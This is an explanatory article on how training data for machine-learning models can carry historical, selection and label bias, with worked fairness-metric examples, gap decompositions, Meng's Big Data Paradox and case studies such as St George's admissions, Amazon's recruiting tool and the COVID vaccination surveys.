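# Measuring Bias in Training Data: Historical Bias, Selection Bias and Label Bias

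## What it means for a dataset to be biased

Training data are the records from which a machine-learning model learns to make predictions. Hospitals, banks, courts and welfare agencies use such models to rank patients, loan applicants, defendants and claimants, and the records usually describe people those institutions have dealt with in the past. In everyday use, a dataset is biased if training on it leads a model to disadvantage a protected group, meaning people who share an attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability, for which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern.

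In everyday use, "biased" can refer to three separate faults in a dataset. Historical bias is unwanted inequality in the world, which even accurate and complete data reproduce. Selection bias is a systematic difference between the people in the dataset and the people on whom an institution will use the model. Label bias is a difference between the recorded outcome and the outcome that matters, with a size or direction that varies systematically by group. One dataset can have all three, and fixing one often does nothing to reduce another.

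### Learning from a table of past cases

Most models that rank people come from supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers. An employer's table might have one row for each past employee. Some columns hold features, such as years of experience, degree and postcode. One column holds the recorded label, the value that the model has to predict: 1 for a good employee, say, and 0 for the rest. A further column may give each person's group. The learning algorithm looks for a function *f* that turns features into predictions with the smallest average error over the *n* rows:

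minimize (1/*n*) Σ *J*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ stands for the features of person *i*, *y*ᵢ for that person's recorded label, and *J* for a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the label.

This formula treats correct and wrong labels alike. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". If managers gave disabled workers low marks for work as good as their colleagues', those marks have the same weight in the sum as fair ones. Deleting the group column may not help, because other columns can be proxy features, inputs that carry information about group membership. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges and historically black colleges. A model trained on those decisions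 can learn to use the college's name to reject women and black applicants.

Developers check a model on a test set, a portion of the table that they held back from training. This shows whether the model has merely memorized its training rows, but it does not reveal a fault that runs through the whole table, because the held-back rows describe the same kind of people and were labeled by the same managers. A model that repeats the managers' unfair marks will therefore score higher on the test set than a model that corrects them.

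A test score measures how well a model predicts the recorded labels of people in the table, but the institution needs it to predict the intended outcome in the target population. The target population is the people on whom the institution will use the model, and they may differ from the people in the table. A bank wants to score everyone who applies for a loan, for example, but its archive records repayment only for applicants who received one. The intended outcome is what the model is supposed to predict, whether or not anyone recorded it, and the recorded label may differ from it. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its files record whom the police arrested again. Arrest is then a proxy label, a recorded value that stands in for the intended outcome. A well-known health algorithm similarly used the cost of care as a proxy for illness.

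*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from historical data as accurately as possible. Judges may have released far fewer people from some groups, so the data do not represent those groups. Police may be less likely to catch reoffenders from some groups, so the labels for those groups are wrong more often. Or it may be unjust to base the decision on predicted reoffending at all. Predicting the recorded label more accurately would not fix any of these problems.

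The choice of target population can hide unfairness. People become defendants because a police officer decided to arrest them, and they may apply for a loan because a lender sent them an offer. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, warn that a model can meet every fairness criterion among such people even when the process that selected them was unfair.

### The statistical and the moral sense

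In statistics, bias is systematic error. If θ̂ estimates a true value θ, its bias is E[θ̂] − θ, the average error over many repetitions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this is strictly a property of an estimator, not of data, but people call a dataset biased in this sense when estimates made from it tend to miss in one direction. In the moral sense, bias means unjust disadvantage.

Statistical bias and disadvantage to a group can each occur without the other. A blood-pressure cuff that reads five units too high on every arm produces statistically biased data but disadvantages no group relative to another. Mitchell and colleagues describe a lender whose data on applicants' incomes are representative and accurate, and so have no statistical bias. But if women were systematically paid less, a model that uses income can carry that wage gap into lending.

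Mitchell and colleagues describe the two senses of bias as gaps between three worlds: the world as it should and could be, the world as it is, and the world according to the data. Societal bias, their term for injustice that the data record accurately, is the gap between the first and second worlds. Statistical bias is the gap between the second and third. Historical bias is therefore societal, while selection bias and label bias are statistical. The two gaps can be connected. For example, heavier policing of people of color is an injustice that also makes arrests a distorted measure of crime.

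The distinction matters in practice because the two gaps need different evidence. Better sampling or more careful measurement can, at least in principle, show how far a dataset departs from the world as it is, but establishing how far the world is from what it should be requires a moral judgment. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that problems of this second kind may have no technical solution.

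### Where each kind of bias enters

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) opens with an invented scenario about two engineers. The first finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more images of women until her data has as many women as men, and the detector improves on women. Her co-worker has a dataset of job candidates and the ratings people gave them. His model classifies women as suitable much less often than men. Encouraged by her success, he adds many more female candidates to his data, but the gap remains.

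The first engineer had too few examples of women. Her remedy worked because the labels were accurate, since people can generally tell from a photograph whether someone is smiling. The second engineer used human ratings in place of candidates' actual qualifications, and the raters had marked women down. Suppose they called 80 of every 100 qualified men suitable, but only 60 of every 100 qualified women. A model trained on 500 qualified women would learn a figure near 60 percent. With 5,000, it would learn the same figure with less uncertainty, because the additional ratings from the same raters would contain the same error.

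In Suresh and Guttag's notation, a sampling function *s* picks *n* people out of a population of *N*, and a separate function *t* turns each person's true outcome into a recorded label. Collecting more data changes *s*, but the new people's outcomes still pass through *t*, so any fault in *t* remains. Anyone who repairs a dataset by changing only *s* therefore assumes, usually without saying so, that *t* is acceptable. Choosing a better label changes *t* but doesn't add the people whom *s* left out.

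| Step | Kind of bias | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Historical bias | The true outcomes are themselves unequal in an unwanted way | Women earn less, and the income data show it correctly |
| Sampling | Selection bias | The people in the table differ from the target population | Too few images of women |
| Labelling | Label bias | The recorded label departs from the intended outcome, more for some groups | Raters undervalue qualified women |

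Historical bias arises before sampling and measurement, and Suresh and Guttag stress that it remains even when both are perfect. Their framework has three further categories for problems that arise when developers build, test or deploy a model. They call the sampling problem "representation bias", which is slightly wider than underrepresentation. A group is underrepresented when its share of the dataset is smaller than its share of the target population. A group that makes up 5 percent of both is not underrepresented, but a model may still be less reliable for its members because it has few examples of them.

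The smile detector and the hiring model are illustrations, not experiments, and real engineers seldom learn so quickly which fault they are dealing with. Still, the scenario shows that the same problem, worse results for women, can have different causes that call for different fixes.

### The vocabulary

*Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, gave an early classification of bias. It distinguished three kinds found in computer systems in general: preexisting bias, which comes from social institutions; technical bias, which comes from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which appears only when a system is in use.

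*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014; published in the *California Law Review* in 2016) turned attention to the data. Barocas and Selbst approached the subject through Title VII, the American employment discrimination law. They argued that an algorithm can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers, reflect biases widespread in society, or find "useful" regularities that are in fact old patterns of exclusion. In testimony in 2015, they also distinguished past assessments affected by prejudice from skewed samples, which is close to the present distinction between label bias and selection bias. Suresh and Guttag proposed finer categories because they found phrases such as "training data bias" too broad to guide a solution.

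The terms are still unsettled. What some researchers call selection bias, others call sampling bias or representation bias. Label bias often goes under "measurement bias", a term that also covers errors in the features. (In sequence labelling, "label bias" is an unrelated defect of models that choose tags one step at a time, and in work on prompting language models it is a model's preference for certain answer words whatever the question.)

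Researchers also disagree about the standard against which a label counts as wrong. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) compares the recorded label with the label that a person would have in an ideal fair world. By that standard, a correctly recorded low grade that resulted from unjustly poor schooling can count as label bias. If the standard is the world as it is, the grade is correct and the inequality behind it is historical bias. Two auditors could therefore agree on every fact about a dataset but classify its bias differently.

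### Measuring differences between groups

A few measures come up often in discussions of bias, and a small invented example is enough to define them. A clinic's model gives each patient a score, intended as the probability that the patient has a certain illness. The clinic offers a follow-up appointment to everyone who scores 0.5 or more. The table shows 100 patients from each of two groups.

| Score | Group A: patients | Group A: recorded as ill | Group B: patients | Group B: recorded as ill |
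|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 70 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 20 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 100 | 35 |

The **base rate** is the share of a group with the positive label: 0.50 in group A and 0.35 in group B.

The **demographic parity difference** is the gap between groups in the share with a positive label or a positive prediction. For the labels, it is 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15. The clinic offers appointments to 30 patients in group B and 60 in group A, so the gap for the predictions is wider, at 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30.

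The **equal opportunity difference** compares the share of people with the positive label whom the model correctly classifies in each group. In group A, the model correctly classifies 42 of 50, or 0.84. In group B, it correctly classifies 21 of 35, or 0.60. The difference is 0.60 − 0.84 = −0.24. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this measure and a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which also requires equal rates of false alarms.

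**Calibration** within groups means that, in each group, a score matches the frequency of the label among the people who receive that score. Of the patients with a score of 0.2, 20 percent in each group are recorded as ill, and the other two scores also match. The model is perfectly calibrated even though it finds a smaller share of the ill patients in group B than in group A. Calibration and equal true positive rates often conflict when base rates differ, and choosing between them partly means choosing whose perspective to take. Mitchell and colleagues associate equal true positive rates with the people the model scores, here the ill patients, and the criteria related to calibration with the decision-maker, who knows only the score.

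The **AUC** (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.79 in group A and 0.74 in group B.

These figures are based on the assumption that the labels are correct. Suppose that doctors failed to diagnose 15 ill patients in group B, all with a score of 0.2. The true base rate in group B is then 0.50, the same as in group A. The model finds 21 of 50 ill patients in group B, not 21 of 35, so the equal opportunity difference is −0.42. Of the group B patients with a score of 0.2, 41 percent are ill, so calibration fails, and the group's AUC falls to 0.63. Only the demographic parity difference for predictions is unchanged, at −0.30, because it does not use labels. Mitchell and colleagues give poorly measured outcomes as one reason to look only at decisions.

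A model that reproduced the recorded labels perfectly would be even harder to fault. Hardt and colleagues designed equalized odds so that a perfect predictor always satisfies it, which is an advantage when the labels are correct. Here, such a model would have an equal opportunity difference of zero even though it missed 15 of the 50 ill patients in group B and none in group A.

Legast and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with student records. They started from four datasets that they treated as fair because male and female students had nearly equal results. To create label bias, they lowered the male students' scores before converting them to pass or fail. To create selection bias, they deleted some rows. They then trained models on the biased data and evaluated each model on both a biased and an original version of the test set. Label bias distorted accuracy and the two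 other measures that depend on labels, but did not change demographic parity or a second measure that uses only predictions. Selection bias distorted all five, though never by as much as label bias at its worst. When the deleted rows were mainly those of male students with low scores, the gap in predictions looked smaller on the biased test set than it was.

Legast and colleagues acknowledge that the original records may have had their own biases, but the two versions can be compared even if the originals are imperfect. An institution with a real archive normally cannot make this comparison because it has only the damaged version.

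## Historical bias: accurate records of an unequal world

Even accurate data can contain historical bias, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women led 5 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Search results with 5 women in every 100 pictures would match that figure but might strengthen the stereotype that chief executives are men. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

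Suresh and Guttag want a range of people, including members of the affected groups, to judge what harm such results could cause, and accept that this judgment may conflict with perfectly accurate data. They define historical bias as a misalignment between the world as it is and the values or objectives that a model should carry forward. Whether data have this bias therefore depends on their purpose. An economist who studies women's access to top jobs needs the 5 percent figure, and "correcting" it would ruin the study.

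### The argument and its objections

The argument for calling accurate data biased has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The record is accurate. It covers the right people and gives their true outcomes.
2. The disparity in the record comes from past injustice.
3. A model that reproduces the disparity will cause or prolong harm.
4. The data are therefore biased for this use.

Critics can object that institutions rarely know whether their records are accurate, so a gap that looks historical may come partly from faulty measurement, as with arrests. Suresh and Guttag reply with a thought experiment in which a perfectly measured record of crime still shows more crime in poorer neighborhoods, for historical reasons, and a model trained on it could still harm residents. The objection still matters in practice, because anyone who says that a dataset "merely reflects society" is claiming that its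 measurements are accurate and should provide evidence for that.

The claim of past injustice also needs support, since groups can differ for innocent reasons. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, and a model that predicted equal rates would be inaccurate. Fairness metrics cannot distinguish innocent gaps from unjust ones. Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, used records of about 130,000 US citizens, each with a score for how likely the person was to sign up for a state agency's services. They treated these scores as the truth, although an earlier model had produced them. By these scores, 12 percent of the black citizens and 54 percent of the white citizens had a positive label. All six metrics they tested detected bias in a model's predictions even when the data contained no added bias.

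Evidence about the cause of a gap has to come from outside the dataset, for example from the history of a school system or a pay scale. Even when the cause is known, it may not settle what to do. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) use two counterexamples to argue that there are exceptions to the rule that a decision-maker should select equal shares of each group if, and only if, the differences between groups come from unjust social disparities or measurement errors.

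Whether a model causes harm depends on the decision that follows its prediction. Baumann describes a system that Austria's public employment service used to score job seekers on their employment prospects. It systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programs. The same predictions could have helped these groups if the service had given the most support to people with the lowest scores. Baumann also worked with the human services department in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on a system that directs rental assistance. Editing the county's records so that every group appeared equally likely to need help would have made the system worse at finding the people who did. The argument still stands, but these cases limit its conclusion to a particular use of the data.

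Another objection is that accurate data should not be called biased, and in the statistical sense they are not. On this view, the fault lies with the society that produced the inequality, or with the institution that chose to base decisions on it, and calling the data biased may lead engineers to look for errors that do not exist. A defender of the term can answer that a bank cannot undo a wage gap but can choose its training data, so a warning attached to the dataset reaches someone who can act on it. This part of the dispute is largely about wording, since the two sides can agree on the facts and the remedy as long as nobody takes "biased for this use" to mean "wrong".

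### Two assumptions about the same gap

Much of the disagreement over real datasets comes from assumptions about things nobody can observe. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish three spaces. The construct space holds the qualities an institution would like to base its decision on, the observed space holds what it can measure, and the decision space holds the outcomes, such as admission or rejection. A college, for example, may care about ability and determination but have only grades and test scores.

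Friedler and colleagues name two assumptions that people make when they don't know whether groups truly differ. "What you see is what you get" means that measurements match the underlying qualities, apart from small errors, so observed differences are real. "We're all equal" means that all groups have nearly the same distribution of the underlying qualities. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) explains that some assumption of this kind is necessary because the true outcome is typically impossible to measure, so in practice nobody knows whether it is the same for both groups.

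Suppose a college has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B pass its entrance test. If the test measures ability accurately ("what you see is what you get"), the groups differ in ability, and the college treats similar applicants similarly by admitting everyone who passes. If the groups are equal in ability, the test produced the 20-point gap, and the college should admit about the same share of each. Evidence can favor one assumption over the other. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, function differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of those students' ability.

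"We're all equal" also has a second reading. The groups may really differ in achievement, but for reasons outside their members' control, such as the quality of the neighborhood school, and the college should treat them as if they were equal. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both readings because the mathematical outcome is the same. Hertweck and colleagues object that this hides where the difference arises. They separate innate potential from realized ability, and call the inequalities that turn equal potential into unequal ability "life's bias". Measurement bias enters later, when a test misstates the ability that people have. With this distinction, the college's 20-point gap can have at least three explanations:

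| Assumption | Source of the gap | Verdict on the data |
|---|---|---|
| The test is accurate, and the groups differ in ability for reasons that involve no injustice | A real difference | No bias |
| The test is accurate, and the groups have equal potential, but group B had unjustly poor schools | Unjust life's bias | Historical bias |
| The groups have equal ability, but the test understates group B's | The test | Measurement bias, or label bias if the test result is the label |

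*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that apparent disagreements about fairness come more from such assumptions than from the choice of fairness metric. If the college trusts a faulty test, it turns away able applicants from group B. If it equalizes admissions when the groups do differ in ability, Friedler and colleagues point out, it can reject people in the stronger group while admitting less able people from the other. The college's aim also matters. It might want to reward achievement at the time of admission or potential at birth, and the same scores could measure achievement well but potential poorly.

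### Past decisions as training labels

Hiring and admissions records are also hard to classify, because they can accurately show who was hired or admitted and still be a poor measure of who deserved to be.

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied how he and his colleagues screened applications and began writing a program to do the same. He wrote the rules himself but adjusted the program until it reproduced the screening panel's judgments, much as a learning algorithm fits its labels. By 1979 its decisions matched the panel's 90 to 95 percent of the time, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and it deducted three points on average from women. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred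 it from surname and place of birth.

Two lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview because of their sex or racial origin. They stressed that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. When an internal review questioned the use of names and birthplaces, Franglen likewise answered that the rules came from data on previous admissions.

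Franglen's answer is good only if the school wanted to know whom the panel would have chosen. For that purpose the record was accurate, and its inequality was historical bias. If the school wanted to know who would become a good doctor, the panel's gradings were a proxy label with label bias, because they undervalued women and people with non-European names. Institutions seldom want to predict their own past decisions for their own sake, so label bias is usually the more useful classification, and it gives them a reason to look for a better measure of merit. But a better measure might not close the gap, because unjust schooling could have left some applicants less prepared.

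In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, citing five people familiar with the project, that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool it began building in 2014. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models penalized résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. They also favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the models neutral to the particular terms it had found, but this did not rule out discrimination in other ways.

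How to classify this case depends on what label the models learned to predict, which Dastin's account does not specify. If the label was Amazon's past hiring decisions, and those decisions undervalued women, the case resembles St George's. If the models instead selected résumés similar to those of current engineers, they could have gone wrong even if every past decision was fair. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that such a search is virtually certain to reproduce the demographics of the existing workforce. The models also often recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

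### Measuring the disparity

The raw gap in base rates is the simplest measure of a disparity in the records, but it can mislead in either direction. At St George's, 12 percent of students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked good by comparison. Lowry and Macpherson noted that such percentages mean little without the group's share of applicants. Hinnefeld and colleagues describe the opposite problem in graduate admissions at Berkeley. The combined figures showed a bias against women, but the bias reversed within individual departments, because women applied more often to departments that accepted few people.

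A decomposition splits the raw gap into a part that goes with differences in the groups' characteristics and a part that does not. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a version in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently developed versions based on regression in 1973. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the methods coincide when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are categories and the regression is linear. Here are an employer's invented records:

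| Experience | Men: applicants | Men: hired | Women: applicants | Women: hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years or more | 70 | 42 (60%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Under five years | 30 | 6 (20%) | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 48 (48%) | 100 | 32 (32%) |

The raw gap is 16 percentage points. For each level of experience, let *p* and *q* be the shares of men and women at that level, and *r* and *s* their hiring rates. Kitagawa's formula is:

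gap = Σ (*p* − *q*)(*r* + *s*)/2 + Σ (*r* − *s*)(*p* + *q*)/2

The left-hand sum is the "explained" part, which comes from differences in experience. It equals 0.30 × 0.55 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.105, or 10.5 points. The other sum is the "unexplained" part, which comes from different hiring rates at the same level of experience. It equals 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.055, or 5.5 points.

Kitagawa's formula averages the two groups' figures. Many analysts instead take one group as the reference, keep its hiring rates at each level of experience, and calculate how many of its members would get jobs if they had the other group's experience. With the women's experience, 36 percent of the men would get jobs instead of 48 percent, so experience explains 12 points of the gap. With the men's experience, 41 percent of the women would get jobs instead of 32 percent, so experience explains 9 points.

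The choice of reference can even change the sign of the explained part when a characteristic raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, among whom men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to the gap. With men as the reference, they reduced it by 0.7 points, although that estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of patients, at least one part of the decomposition changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5 percent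 level. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts to always report both directions.

The explained 10.5 points may still be the result of injustice. Women in the employer's records may have less experience because other firms refused to hire them. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a British study of ethnic and gender gaps, interprets the explained part as unequal exposure to the social conditions that affect mental health. Deleting the column for sex would not remove the explained part from the employer's gap. A model that is given only applicants' experience, and predicts the combined hiring rate for men and women at each level, would still give men an average score 11 points higher than women's.

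The unexplained part includes the effect of anything the records leave out, so it does not directly measure discrimination either. Adding characteristics to the analysis can shrink the unexplained part even though the decisions were no fairer. If an analyst at St George's had included the panel's gradings among the applicants' characteristics, the gradings might have "explained" nearly all of the gap in interviews, because they already reflected the discrimination.

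## Selection bias: who is missing from the data

Accurate records can also mislead because of whom they leave out. Each person in the target population has an inclusion indicator *R*, which is 1 if they are in the dataset and 0 if they are not. Each person also has features *x* and an outcome *y*, which the institution sees only if *R* is 1. As Zadrozny (2004) explains in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, the dataset has no selection bias if *R* is independent of both *x* and *y*, because the included people are then a random sample.

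How much missing people distort an estimate depends on why they are missing. Suppose a health service wants to know how common an illness is among 1,000 people, half of them under 60. If 50 of the younger people and 150 of the older people are ill, the true rate is 20 percent.

Records are missing completely at random if everyone has the same chance of inclusion, for example because a service picks half of the population by lottery. Records are missing at random if the chance depends only on known features. Older people are less likely to own a smartphone, so a health app would include fewer of them, but among people of the same age, the ill and the healthy might be equally likely to use it. The name is misleading, since the dataset can be far from a random sample. Records are missing not at random if the chance depends on the outcome even among people with the same features, for example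 because ill people feel too unwell to use the app. Single answers can go missing in the same way. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) gives the example of people with weak opinions who skip a survey question.

| Chance of inclusion | Under 60: recorded as ill | 60 and over: recorded as ill | Apparent overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone (completely at random) | 25 of 250 (10%) | 75 of 250 (30%) | 20% |
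| 80% under 60, 20% from 60 (at random, given age) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 14% |
| 60% if healthy, 20% if ill (not at random) | 10 of 280 (4%) | 30 of 240 (13%) | 8% |

If inclusion in the data depends only on age, the overall illness rate is wrong, but the rate within each age group is still right. If inclusion depends on illness itself, the rates within age groups are wrong too.

A model can be accurate even when the averages in its training data are wrong. If records are missing at random, people with given features have the same outcomes inside and outside the dataset, so a method that learns only how outcomes depend on features can still learn that relationship correctly. Zadrozny tested this on a standard dataset of American incomes by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. The extra error from the biased sample shrank as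 the training set grew with logistic regression, but with naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another within each class, the error rose as the biased training set grew.

Even if a model is sound, measures of its fairness may be wrong. In *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) studied datasets that include only people whom an earlier decision let in, such as approved borrowers. They proved that error rates and selection rates calculated for each group from such data are generally wrong for the whole population, however large the dataset. In one experiment on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, a method meant to equalize selection rates left a gap between groups of 2 percentage points on the incomplete training data and 27 points on the test data.

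### A wrong share and too few people

A group can be sampled in proportion to its share of the population and still have too few members in a dataset. A random sample of 2,000 people from a population with a 5 percent minority would include about 1,900 people from the majority and 100 from the minority. If half of each group has an illness, the 95 percent margin of error for the illness rate is about 2 percentage points for the majority and 10 for the minority.

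Adding 1,800 people from the minority would make the two margins equal, but the minority would then be half of the dataset. Deliberately overrepresenting a group in this way, called oversampling, is often sensible as long as analysts correct for it when they calculate figures for the whole population.

A dataset can also have both faults. According to Suresh and Guttag, about 45 percent of the images in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labeled images, came from the United States, 2.1 percent from India and 1 percent from China. India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people. The Indian share is about 25,000 images, or only 25 per category if spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 study by Shankar and colleagues, who found that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on images of some categories, such as "bridegroom",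 from Pakistan and India than on those from North America and Western Europe.

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made this kind of gap widely known. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Two existing benchmarks were 80 and 86 percent lighter-skinned, so they built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. In 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rates for darker-skinned women were 18 to 30 percentage points lower in newer versions of the three products.

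These figures describe old products, and they are weaker evidence about training data than people often assume, because the companies had not published theirs. The study did show directly that the usual test sets had too few darker-skinned faces to reveal the problem.

Newer benchmarks record more about each person. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Alice Xiang and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom gave consent. Some of the models the researchers tested were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, which the researchers traced to the greater variety of those people's hairstyles. Counting the women and men in a training set would not reveal this kind of gap, because a set with equal numbers of each could still have few examples of any one hairstyle.

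### Why a very large dataset can still mislead

Collecting data on more people helps when a dataset has too few of them, but it helps much less when the collection method keeps drawing an unrepresentative group. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng shows how much less in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), using an identity that compares the average outcome in a dataset with the average in the population.

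Let *N* be the size of the population, *n* the number of people in the dataset and *f* = *n*/*N* the share included. The dataset's average is the population average of *R* × *y* divided by the population average of *R*, which is *f*. Subtract the true average of *y*, and what remains is the covariance of *R* and *y*, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives √((1 − *f*)/*f*), which equals √((*N* − *n*)/*n*). The result is:

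error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between inclusion and the outcome across the whole population, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome. Meng stresses that the identity is exact and needs no assumption about how people entered the dataset, although the recorded outcomes must be correct.

Suppose a dataset covers 100,000 people from a population of 1,000,000, half of whom have some condition, so that *σ* is 0.5, and suppose the correlation *ρ* is 0.01. The error is 0.01 × √(900,000/100,000) × 0.5 = 0.01 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. A correlation this small means that 10.3 percent of people with the condition are in the dataset, compared with 9.7 percent of people without it.

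Meng expresses the loss as an effective sample size, the number of random draws that would give the same mean squared error. It is approximately *f*/((1 − *f*)*ρ*²), which here is 0.1/(0.9 × 0.0001), or about 1,100. The standard margin of error, however, is calculated from all 100,000 records and is only about 0.3 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In this example, an analyst would report that between 51.2 and 51.8 percent of people have the condition, when the true figure is 50 percent.

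If the population and the dataset were both 100 times larger, the same correlation would produce the same error, so a dataset of 10 million people would still be only about as accurate as a random sample of 1,100. Meng used a survey of the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and reporting support for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

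The identity can also explain a false gap between groups. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 50 percent, and the dataset includes a tenth of each. If *ρ* is 0.01 in one group and −0.01 in the other, the dataset will show a gap of 3 percentage points.

An auditor cannot calculate *ρ* from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has *R* = 1. The auditor also needs either the true average from another source or an assumption about how people entered the dataset. The identity applies to averages, and Meng describes predictions about individuals as a harder problem. Even so, *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a study of the limits of passively collected data, reaches a similar conclusion about data quantity and quality.

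### The vaccination surveys

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign was a rare chance to measure *ρ*, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three online surveys.

| Survey | Typical responses | Error in May 2021 |
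|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

By the end of May, the Delphi–Facebook survey estimated that 70 percent of adults were vaccinated, while the CDC's figure was 53 percent, as the Harvard Gazette reported in *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). Bradley and colleagues calculated that the survey's 250,000 weekly responses in April were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The 95 percent intervals from the Axios–Ipsos survey contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

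The identity is algebra, so no survey could have refuted it, but the comparison showed how small a correlation can produce an error this large in practice. With about 255 million adults in the country, a 17-point error in a survey of 250,000 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.01.

How each survey recruited people probably explains much of the difference. Delphi–Facebook invited active Facebook users, and the Census Bureau could contact only households for which it had a phone number or email address. Ipsos recruited by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. Being small did not make a survey accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the benchmark.

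The designers of the Delphi–Facebook survey did not dispute that it overestimated vaccination, but they objected to the paper's conclusion about the survey. In *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an early version of the paper, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) said they had built the survey to detect changes and compare places. It did this far better than ten random draws could. They estimated that, by the summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did. They also argued that the calculated correlation reflects false answers as well as selection, since some respondents may have misreported their vaccination.

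Bradley and colleagues accept that their measure includes errors of both kinds. They also found that the survey ranked the states poorly in March but much better by May. The evidence supports them on changes over time, however. The survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the speed of vaccination as well as the level. A dataset can therefore be adequate for ranking places but poor for estimating rates, which agrees with Meng's view that data quality depends on the question.

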